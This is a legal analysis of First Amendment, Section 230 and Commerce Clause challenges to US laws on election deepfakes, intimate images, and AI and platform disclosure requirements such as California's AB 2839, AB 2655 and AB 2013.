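A statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Congress replaced it the next year with a narrower law against telling such lies to get money, property or another tangible benefit. Similarly, a plaintiff suing for fraud or defamation must normally show that the false statement injured someone.

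In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan," published a video labeled as parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "deep state puppet." Elon Musk reposted it, and it drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said it should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a timeline by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The court combined his suit with others filed by the satirical website The Babylon Bee, the attorney Kelly Chang Rickert, X and the video platform Rumble.

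AB 2839 applied to people who posted or shared fakes. According to the official digest quoted in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*, the law banned knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election material with malice within 120 days before an election, and in some cases up to 60 days after it. The material had to look authentic to a reasonable person and be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The law allowed satire only with a label stating that the creator had manipulated the material for that purpose. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue for damages.

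In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, who sits on the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, stopped the state from enforcing most of AB 2839. On August 29, 2025, he ruled for Kohls, the Bee and Rickert in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject, because it banned fakes that embarrassed a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered the same candidate. The law also let candidates and broadcasters publish fakes with a disclaimer while banning most other speakers from publishing them at all.

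Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told people not to vote. But he found that the state had not tried less restrictive measures. Defamation and privacy law already protected people whose reputations a fake had damaged. The state could have funded public education, or limited the law to lies about when and how to vote, to falsehoods that actually intimidated voters, or to lawsuits by candidates harmed by a fake.

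The judge also relied on counter-speech, the principle that the remedy for false speech is more speech. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct, but Judge Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes were already working at scale. This reasoning is weakest for a convincing fake released the night before a vote, when nobody has time to reply. But AB 2839 applied for four months before an election, so that scenario couldn't justify the whole law.

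California argued that real satire was safe because nobody would mistake it for an authentic recording. Judge Mendez found that people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had argued earlier that a voter might believe the Harris video. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video, which Mendez treated as evidence that the law was vague. He also thought that nobody could consistently apply the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects, since a fake speech about open borders might please one voter and repel another.

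Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who wrote the law, defended the label as a simple request to "mark that video as digitally altered," according to the Free Speech Center's *Calif. laws cracking down on election deepfakes by AI face legal challenges* (2024). Mendez found that the required text was so large that it would fill the screen in many videos, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." When California offered to give up the size rule, Mendez replied that if the ban fell and only the label rule survived, comedians would have to label their work and people who meant to deceive would not. He also held that strict scrutiny applies to compelled factual statements outside commercial speech, even in a law meant only to promote transparency. That holding could matter to AI developers who object to publishing safety plans.

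His injunction protects only the three plaintiffs, so it leaves officials free to enforce AB 2839 against other people.

### Why AB 2655 fell to Section 230

AB 2655 applied to websites and apps with at least a million California users. They had to provide a way to report fakes and answer each report within 36 hours. They had 72 hours to remove the worst election fakes and label certain others. They also had to find and delete close copies of anything they removed. Candidates, election officials and government lawyers could seek court orders to enforce these duties. The law exempted satire, even if unlabeled, but did not define the term.

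Mendez held that AB 2655 was displaced by Section 230, the federal law that overrides state laws treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts, and did not reach the First Amendment claims. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for Rumble and the satirists, quotes his explanation that removing posts is what publishers do and that adding a label resembles editing. The law's reporting tool existed only to serve the removal and labeling duties. Mendez also thought compliance would be nearly impossible, because a platform would need to know what at least 866 candidates in 2026 had and had not said.

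Legislators knew the law might conflict with Section 230. The first version of the bill included a sentence disclaiming any effect on Section 230, but they deleted it a month later. A Senate committee then predicted that the law would face a Section 230 challenge.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. California separately agreed not to enforce it against any other online service unless a higher court throws out the judgment. The state appealed on September 19, 2025, and argues that the law requires platforms only to respond to reports, not to search for fakes. The latest step on Hamilton Lincoln's timeline is the challengers' brief of March 11, 2026. A win on Section 230 might not help the state for long, because the case would return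 to the First Amendment claims. The challengers argue in their brief that California has already conceded that AB 2655 discriminates by political content.

### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's 2023 law is narrower. It criminalizes spreading a deepfake within a set period before an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it in September 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino denied a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She also excluded a declaration from the state's expert on misinformation, which cited articles that an AI tool had invented.

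The Eighth Circuit upheld Provinzino's decision on February 9, 2026. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Kohls did not have standing, according to Moreno's *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* (2026). Provinzino had reasoned that the law did not reach videos Kohls labeled as parody, because a reasonable viewer would not believe them. In California, Mendez reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Kohls's work. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* lists a March 9 request for the full court to rehear the case as the latest filing.

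X filed its own suit over the Minnesota law. The trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On December 2, 2025, Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring the Section 230 claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X was "agnostic" about why its users spread deepfakes. X had offered no evidence that it ever spread one with the intent to affect an election, and its lawyer conceded the point. The law's intent requirement thus kept a platform that was indifferent to its users' purposes from challenging the law under Section 230.

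None of these rulings decided whether the Minnesota law violates the First Amendment. Judges in two other states who reached the First Amendment question ruled against the government. Hawaii's Act 191 banned distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional on January 30, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Her injunction is permanent, as Calvert (2026) noted in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

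Montana requires disclaimers on negative political ads that use AI. Three candidates complained to the state after a political committee mailed flyers showing photographs of candidates with pride flags and preferred pronouns added. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a judge granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026, finding that the law was content- and viewpoint-based and not narrowly tailored. The order bars enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer.

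### Intimate images

Most states also punish people who share private sexual images of others without their consent. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld such laws, three of them under strict scrutiny.

In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court refused to treat sexual images shared without consent as unprotected speech, but upheld the state's law against sharing them under strict scrutiny. The law requires intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown, and a disclosure that would harm a reasonable person. The court found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing the serious injury these images cause, and that they usually have nothing to do with public affairs. It dismissed the charges because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect privacy when she sent the pictures to a man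 she was not in a relationship with.

The Illinois law requires no intent to harm. In *People v. Austin* (2019), a woman had found her fiancé's nude pictures of a neighbor and mailed them to relatives to explain why the engagement had ended. The state supreme court upheld the law 5–2 under intermediate scrutiny, treating it as a privacy rule much like those that protect medical records. The dissenters thought it was plainly content-based, and they had a point, since a judge must look at a picture to know whether the law covers it. The Minnesota and Indiana courts did apply strict scrutiny to their states' laws, in *State v. Casillas* (2020) and *State v. Katz* (2022), and upheld both.

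The usefulness of counter-speech partly explains the difference from the election cases. A candidate can answer a fake speech by denying it, but someone whose nude photograph has reached her employer gains nothing by replying. These laws also restrict public debate very little, because people can nearly always discuss a subject without publishing a private person's intimate pictures.

All four cases involved real images. A fake nude reveals no private fact, so the privacy argument is weaker, though the humiliation may be just as great. The closest federal precedent is *United States v. Anderson* (2014), in which a man put his underage half-sister's face on a sexual picture of adults and sent it to her. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld his conviction. No similar ruling settles the question for fake nudes of adults.

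Legislators passed Minnesota's nudification ban by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), and the same appeals court halted it in October 2026. The ban addresses the same injury as the intimate-image laws, but it penalizes the company that supplies the tool rather than the person who shares the picture. The state would therefore have to justify a burden on software that people may also use lawfully.

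### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, places a duty on platforms and makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent. The ban includes computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The prosecutor must show that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. A separate offense covers images of minors and depends on the publisher's purpose, such as humiliating the child.

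Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, which campaigned for the act, reported the first seizures of web domains under it.

The removal duty resembles AB 2655, but Section 230 is a smaller obstacle to it because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute. *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?* (Greeno, 2025) argues that Section 230 does not bar enforcement, but that the act's ambiguous terms and few exceptions could chill lawful speech. The criminal provision's exception for matters of public concern does not apply to removal requests. A platform also risks a penalty for keeping an unlawful image but is legally protected if it removes a lawful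 one in good faith.

No court appears to have ruled on the act's constitutionality. The criminal provision will probably survive a challenge, at least for real images, because it has most of the limits that state courts relied on. The removal duty is more vulnerable. A news site ordered to take down a newsworthy photograph would make a better plaintiff than a large platform, because the platform would have to argue publicly for more time to remove revenge pornography.

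### Features of the laws that failed and survived

| Law | State of mind | Harm | Consent of the person shown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Knowing distribution, with malice | "Reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate or confidence in an election | No general exception | Blocked for three plaintiffs |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | None required | Makes it legal | In force, with no ruling on the speech claim |
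| Vermont intimate-image law | Intent to harm, harass or coerce | Enough to harm a reasonable person | Makes it legal | Upheld under strict scrutiny |
| Illinois intimate-image law | Intentional sharing | None required | Makes it legal | Upheld under intermediate scrutiny |
| Take It Down Act (adults) | Knowing publication | Intended or actual | Makes it legal | In force, with no ruling found |

Requiring bad intent helps a law survive in court, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. AB 2839 required malice and was struck down, while the Illinois law was upheld without requiring intent to harm. Whether there is a real victim seems to matter more. Mendez objected that AB 2839 punished speech before it had harmed anyone and let people sue even if the speech had not harmed them. The Illinois law does not require proof of harm either, but it applies only when someone has shared a private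 image of an identifiable person.

Consent works well as a test in the intimate-image laws because speakers can usually tell before posting whether they have it. It would work badly in an election law because politicians rarely agree to be mocked, so a consent rule lets them block their critics' speech. Minnesota's law may be vulnerable on that ground if a court ever reaches it. Satire exemptions did little to help the California laws, since AB 2839 required a label that spoiled the satire and AB 2655 left platforms to guess what counted as satire.

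Frontier AI statutes are also preventive, but Mendez objected to suppressing speech before it had harmed anyone, and a duty to test a model or secure its weights does not suppress speech. The frontier statutes in California and New York also avoid the problem of who may sue over published safety plans, because they leave enforcement to the state instead of letting anyone who reads a plan sue.

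## Laws that make companies publish information

Frontier AI statutes mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, whereas deepfake laws forbid people to publish certain material. American law has many similar disclosure requirements. Food makers must list ingredients, drug makers must list side effects, and public companies must report their finances. For decades judges upheld most of these rules with little discussion. Since 2018 companies have had more success challenging them, especially in the Ninth Circuit, which would hear any appeal over California's SB 53.

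### The lawyer's advertisement

The lenient standard for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that anyone who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly for not mentioning that losing clients might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because customers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving a fact out. A state may therefore require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" unless the rule is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

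In *Zauderer*, Ohio was correcting a misleading advertisement that a lawyer had chosen to publish. A frontier AI law makes a developer write a new document, even if the developer has published no advertisement and misled nobody. A state that relies on *Zauderer* has to persuade a court that the rule extends that far.

Disclosure laws became harder to defend after *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to announce that they had no license. The Supreme Court ruled against both notices, 5–4. Justice Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but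 an 'uncontroversial' topic." The second notice failed even under *Zauderer* because California presented no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics, and because the requirement was too burdensome. A center with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add 29 words in as many as 13 languages.

Justice Breyer warned in dissent that this reasoning threatened ordinary disclosure laws. Thomas answered that the Court was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A state defending an AI safety disclosure law will quote that sentence, but "long considered permissible" helps least when both the product and the warning are new.

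### What counts as commercial speech

A company can challenge a disclosure law by showing that the required speech isn't commercial, in which case the court will usually apply strict scrutiny. It can also show that the speech is commercial but falls outside *Zauderer*, in which case the court will apply *Central Hudson*.

In its challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law, xAI relies on a Supreme Court definition of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, points out that the Court said commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI left out "usually." Courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether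 the speaker has an economic motive, but these factors suit disclosure laws badly because companies don't write compulsory reports to make a sale.

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Oregon over a law requiring drug makers to explain large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but may withhold trade secrets. The judges treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers information about an actual or potential transaction and had "no independent expressive meaning." It did not matter that the drug makers would have preferred to stay silent, since most companies that must disclose a product's faults would too.

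The other dispute is whether *Zauderer* applies when a state isn't correcting a deception. Most appeals courts that have considered the question think it does. The D.C. Circuit applied it to country-of-origin labels on meat, the Second Circuit to labels on products containing mercury, and the Fifth Circuit to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. But the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules under *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising, most recently in a 2010 case about bankruptcy lawyers. Thomas wrote separately in that case that he would be willing to reexamine the doctrine. In *Moody*, however, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether the Texas and Florida disclosure rules "unduly burden expression," citing *Zauderer*, although neither state was targeting deceptive advertisements. Sokhansanj and Arnold correctly call it a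 minority position to limit *Zauderer* to deception, but that position appeals to some judges.

### Warnings about phones and weedkiller

Berkeley, California, required shops to give every cell-phone buyer a notice written by the city. It began "To assure safety" and warned that anyone carrying a phone in a pocket "may exceed the federal guidelines for exposure to RF radiation." In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to block the requirement. It found the notice literally true because federal rules already required phone makers to put similar information in their manuals. It also held that the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy," although scientists disagreed about the danger of the radiation. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought customers would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley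 had not tried to prove. She had a point, because few people would read the notice as a neutral account of federal guidelines, even though each sentence was accurate. A trial judge struck down the requirement in 2020 on the separate ground that federal law preempted it.

The Ninth Circuit has since given scientific disagreement more weight. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, and it listed the weedkiller glyphosate after an international cancer agency called it a probable carcinogen. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit kept the warning blocked, even a version that mentioned both agencies' views, because the science was in dispute. It had earlier ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms in some cooked foods, for similar reasons.

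These rulings are difficult to reconcile with the one on phones. In both cases the warning accurately described what a public body had concluded, and experts disagreed about how dangerous the product was. The clearest difference is that the phone notice was based on federal safety guidelines, while the weedkiller warning contradicted a federal agency. A state law requiring developers to warn that their models might cause a catastrophe would probably be closer to the weedkiller case, since prominent experts dispute the danger and no federal agency has set a limit for it.

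### Reports on hateful posts and risks to children

AB 587 (2022) required social media companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year to send California's attorney general two reports a year, which the attorney general would publish. Each report had to say whether the company's rules defined "hate speech or racism," "extremism or radicalization," "disinformation or misinformation," harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to explain how the company handled such posts and how many it had removed. X sued, and the trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*.

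The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on September 4, 2024, according to U.S. Chamber (2024), a business lobby that had filed a brief against the law. The judges thought that a company's existing terms of service might well be commercial speech. The reports were different because a company had to fit its policies into "language prescribed by the State" and so reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." Even by saying that its rules did not define hate speech, a company would reveal something about its politics. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the reports more extensive than necessary to inform customers. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting provisions.

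*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided three weeks before the AB 587 ruling, concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022). Before offering a feature that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether its design could expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content." It then had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce or remove each risk it found. The Ninth Circuit held that the law makes businesses give opinions and also "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State." This provision failed strict scrutiny because California had alternatives, such as encouraging filters and educating parents.

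The attorney general could request these assessments, but the public could not see them. Keeping reports confidential therefore does not protect a reporting duty from a First Amendment challenge in the Ninth Circuit if the law makes a business judge lawful speech and act on its judgment.

The judges sent the rest of the act back because the trial court had not analyzed it as *Moody* required. The trial judge issued a second injunction in March 2025. A Ninth Circuit panel heard California's appeal on January 14, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

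### Disclosure rules that did better

The Texas and Florida laws that reached the Supreme Court in *Moody* also contained disclosure rules. Texas made large platforms publish their moderation rules, report regularly on what they removed, and explain each removal to the user. The Fifth Circuit upheld these requirements under *Zauderer* in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce several duties, including publishing moderation standards and telling users when the rules changed. But it blocked a requirement to give a "thorough rationale" for each decision to remove a post, reasoning that a platform that removes millions of posts could not comply and might moderate less to avoid liability. These rulings are no longer binding because the Supreme Court vacated both judgments, but they still show that the size of a disclosure burden can matter apart from its subject. The *X Corp.* judges saw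 no conflict between these rulings and their own, since the Texas and Florida laws required disclosures about moderation in general, while AB 587 singled out particular kinds of speech.

In 2025 the Second Circuit, which would hear an appeal over New York's RAISE Act, made a similar distinction in *Volokh v. James*. A New York law required social networks to publish a policy on how they respond to reports of hateful posts. The judges saw little problem with requiring a network to state its own terms of service, but thought it would be a problem to make the network adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. They asked New York's highest court which of the two the law required.

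California's climate laws roughly fit the same pattern. SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those above $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. A trial judge refused to block either law, but in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while the appeal continued and left SB 253 in place. This fits the pattern because SB 261 requires companies to make judgments, while SB 253 requires them to report numbers. However, the court gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence.

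### The training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, any copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned the data, and how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system. The law covers free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022, but exempts those used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defense. Popular AI notes that it has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

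xAI posted a brief summary the day after it sued, and the state declined to promise that it would not take action against the company. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), this was enough for Judge Jesus Bernal to find a credible threat of enforcement, and so standing.

xAI made its speech claim in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued that a law dictating what it must discuss is content-based, that the exemptions favor some viewpoints, and that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases." It also argued that customers care about how a model performs, not what data it was trained on, so published test results would serve them better than the required data summaries, which would really be useful only to its competitors.

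Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He found that the phrase about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the text or any legislator, and that nothing in the law was meant to influence what models say. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the case did not concern misleading advertising.

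Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to claim that no customer could use the summaries. But he left open whether the law required more than necessary, because neither side had yet developed the evidence. This is a weak point in his ruling, because the state carries the burden under *Central Hudson*. Under the approach the Supreme Court took to COPA, the missing evidence should have counted against California.

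**The trade-secret claim.** The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Whether publishing them was a taking depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Publication could be a taking if the agency had promised secrecy at that time, but not if the company had known that the agency might release the data.

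xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its cleaning methods. Its main theory is that the essence of a trade secret is the right to keep others out, so a law that forces publication takes the whole property at once. Its alternative theory relies on expectations. It began to invest in its data in early 2023, and the bill did not appear until January 2024. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that the law's retroactive reach could help this claim. AB 2013 also has no procedure for withholding secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them.

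Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unusual in content or size. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading." The company could fix this by describing its secrets to the court under seal. It would also have to show that a summary must reveal them, which is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries too. OpenAI's lists only broad groups, such as public material, partner data, and user information. Also, the usual remedy for a taking is payment, not an injunction, although xAI argues that California offers no way to obtain it.

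xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point," and because a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages. The list of topics is also open-ended, so a developer could cover all twelve and still not know whether it had complied. Bernal answered that the twelve topics make "high-level summary" clear enough and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. The law is ambiguous about whether it covers only data used to train a model or all data used in developing it, and he left that question for later.

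xAI's vagueness claim and its takings claim over trade secrets weaken each other. If the law is so unclear that a short, general summary might satisfy it, xAI can't easily show that complying would destroy its secrets. If the attorney general ruled that the law required more detail, the takings claim would be considerably stronger.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a state agency, while AB 2013 makes a company address the public directly. It has no economic motive to publish the summaries, and it compares them to the AB 587 reports that the court rejected in 2024.

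The *Stolfi* argument has some force, since Bernal himself read that case as applying strict scrutiny to direct public disclosures unless they are commercial speech. The argument about motive is weak, because it would make every unwelcome product warning noncommercial speech. The comparison with AB 587 is also weak, because a company can summarize its data in its own words without giving an opinion on any political question.

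Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison when discussing trade secrets at a hearing. The analogy is imperfect because a food label usually doesn't name the supplier, while AB 2013 requires the sources or owners of the datasets. xAI says rivals would use this detail, and it argued in its reply brief that even a partial account would tip them off about what to collect.

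California argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases and limitations might come from. That purpose is reasonable but risky to emphasize in this case, because Bernal upheld the law partly on the ground that its text had nothing to do with bias.

Several outside groups supported the state in July 2026. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, explains in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that it wants a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, provided they don't unduly burden the speaker. In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without knowing about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One reason they gave is benchmark contamination, in which test questions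 end up in the training data and inflate a model's scores. The contamination argument is a better answer to xAI's claim that customers need only test results, because customers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell how far to trust those results.

At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. If a state could require any fact that some customer might want, *Zauderer* would have almost no limit. Bernal noted that customers' curiosity is generally not enough to justify a disclosure law, so California has to tie the information to something more, such as reliability or privacy.

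The court's choice of test will matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of the law worry most about a broad ruling for strict scrutiny, which could endanger nearly any disclosure law. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue. xAI will probably lose, as the same supporters expect, because the judges can reject its appeal simply by agreeing that it has not yet proved enough. But other states would learn very little from that ruling about what they may require.

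### A warning on the screen

AB 56 (2025) will test the rules on warnings. From January 1, 2027, it requires social media platforms to show young users a message that the Surgeon General has linked social media to significant mental health harms and that it "has not been proven safe for young users." The message must fill at least a quarter of the screen when the user first opens the app each day. After three hours of use, it must fill at least three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, then return every hour after that. Opponents sued over the law in October 2026.

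California can argue that the message is literally true, since the Surgeon General issued such a warning in 2023, and that courts have accepted official health warnings for decades. The weedkiller ruling is a serious obstacle, because that warning also accurately reported what a public body had said. The warning's size is another serious obstacle. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring sugary drink advertisements to give a fifth of their space to a health warning, because the city had not shown that it needed so much. A federal judge in Colorado blocked that state's social media warning law in November 2025, and the Fifth Circuit rejected Texas's health warnings for pornography sites. California will probably have difficulty defending AB 56, at least in its present form.

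### Facts and judgments

The table compares the main laws by what they required and who chose the words.

| Law | What the business had to disclose | Who chose the words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's rule on lawyers' advertising | That losing clients may owe costs | The lawyer | Upheld |
| California's notice for licensed clinics | That the state offers abortion services | The state | Ruled likely unconstitutional |
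| Berkeley's phone notice | Federal guidelines on radiation | The city | Upheld on speech grounds |
| California's weedkiller warning | A cancer risk that regulators dispute | The state | Blocked |
| California AB 587 | How it treats hate speech, misinformation and similar posts | The company, under the state's headings | Blocked |
| California's reports on risks to children | Whether its design exposes children to harmful content | The company, answering the state's question | Blocked |
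| Oregon's drug-price reports | Why it raised a price | The company | Upheld |
| California AB 2013 | What data it used | The company | In force, on appeal |

Laws that required a company to disclose facts it already held about its own business mostly survived, while those that made it take a position on a contested question, in the state's chosen terms, mostly failed. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest a slightly different line, between disclosures that explain how a product works and those that imply it is harmful. Their distinction describes well what makes judges uneasy, but it doesn't explain why the Berkeley notice survived or why the AB 587 reports failed.

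The distinction between facts and judgments helps predict how courts will rule, but it is sometimes unclear, and the same document often contains both. A drug company's reasons for raising a price are a matter of fact, but an executive still has to decide which reasons mattered. AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts, yet xAI could argue that explaining how a dataset serves a model's purpose requires a judgment.

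Courts also differ on how much disagreement makes a question contested. The Berkeley judges looked for a heated political controversy, while the weedkiller judges looked for serious disagreement among reputable scientists. The second approach gives companies an incentive to sponsor studies that dispute a danger, and it makes warnings hardest to require when a risk is new. This approach would be a problem for any rule that made a developer describe its model as dangerous.

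Every disclosure law has to use terms the state chooses, or companies would report different things and nobody could compare them. The headings in AB 587 failed because they were politically loaded. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and a requirement to report on the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon also use the state's headings, but few companies would call their view of biological weapons a political opinion. The harder objection to answer is that a plan to prevent a catastrophe mainly informs people who will never buy the product, so a court might not consider it commercial speech.

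The Supreme Court could make much of this irrelevant. It recently declined to reconsider *Zauderer* in a case about graphic cigarette warnings, as Sokhansanj notes, but in July 2026 a request to put the *Stolfi* ruling on hold was still pending before it. If the justices limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, even a law that required companies to publish only plain facts would have to satisfy *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny, and the state would need evidence that publishing them did some good.

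## Limits on state power: interstate commerce and federal preemption

A state law that survives a First Amendment challenge can still fail on two other grounds. The first is the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state regulation that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It is called dormant because it applies even when Congress has not acted. The second is preemption, which lets Congress override state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Critics of state AI laws rely on both when they object to a "patchwork" of rules that a national business can't reasonably follow. Judges accepted that objection to state internet laws in the 1990s but have since become much less receptive to it, and the main threat to the frontier AI statutes now comes from Congress.

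### State copies of the Communications Decency Act

Courts strike down nearly every state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. A law that treats both alike faces the milder test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and fails only if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In the 1980s the Supreme Court struck down two states' liquor-price laws because their "practical effect" was to control sales in other states. Challengers later argued that any law with such an effect was invalid.

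New York's version of the CDA made it a felony to use a computer to send minors sexual material harmful to them. Libraries, online publishers and the ACLU sued, and in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), Judge Loretta Preska blocked the law solely on Commerce Clause grounds, six days before the Supreme Court decided *Reno*.

Preska reasoned that people who post online cannot tell where their readers are, so a Californian would have to obey New York's law even when no New Yorker was involved. She also thought the law would do too little for New York's children to justify chilling speech nationwide, because the state could not realistically prosecute people in other states or countries. She compared the internet to railroads and highways, where the Supreme Court had stopped states from imposing clashing rules. Illinois, for example, had required curved mudguards on trucks while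 Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally travel between them without changing its equipment.

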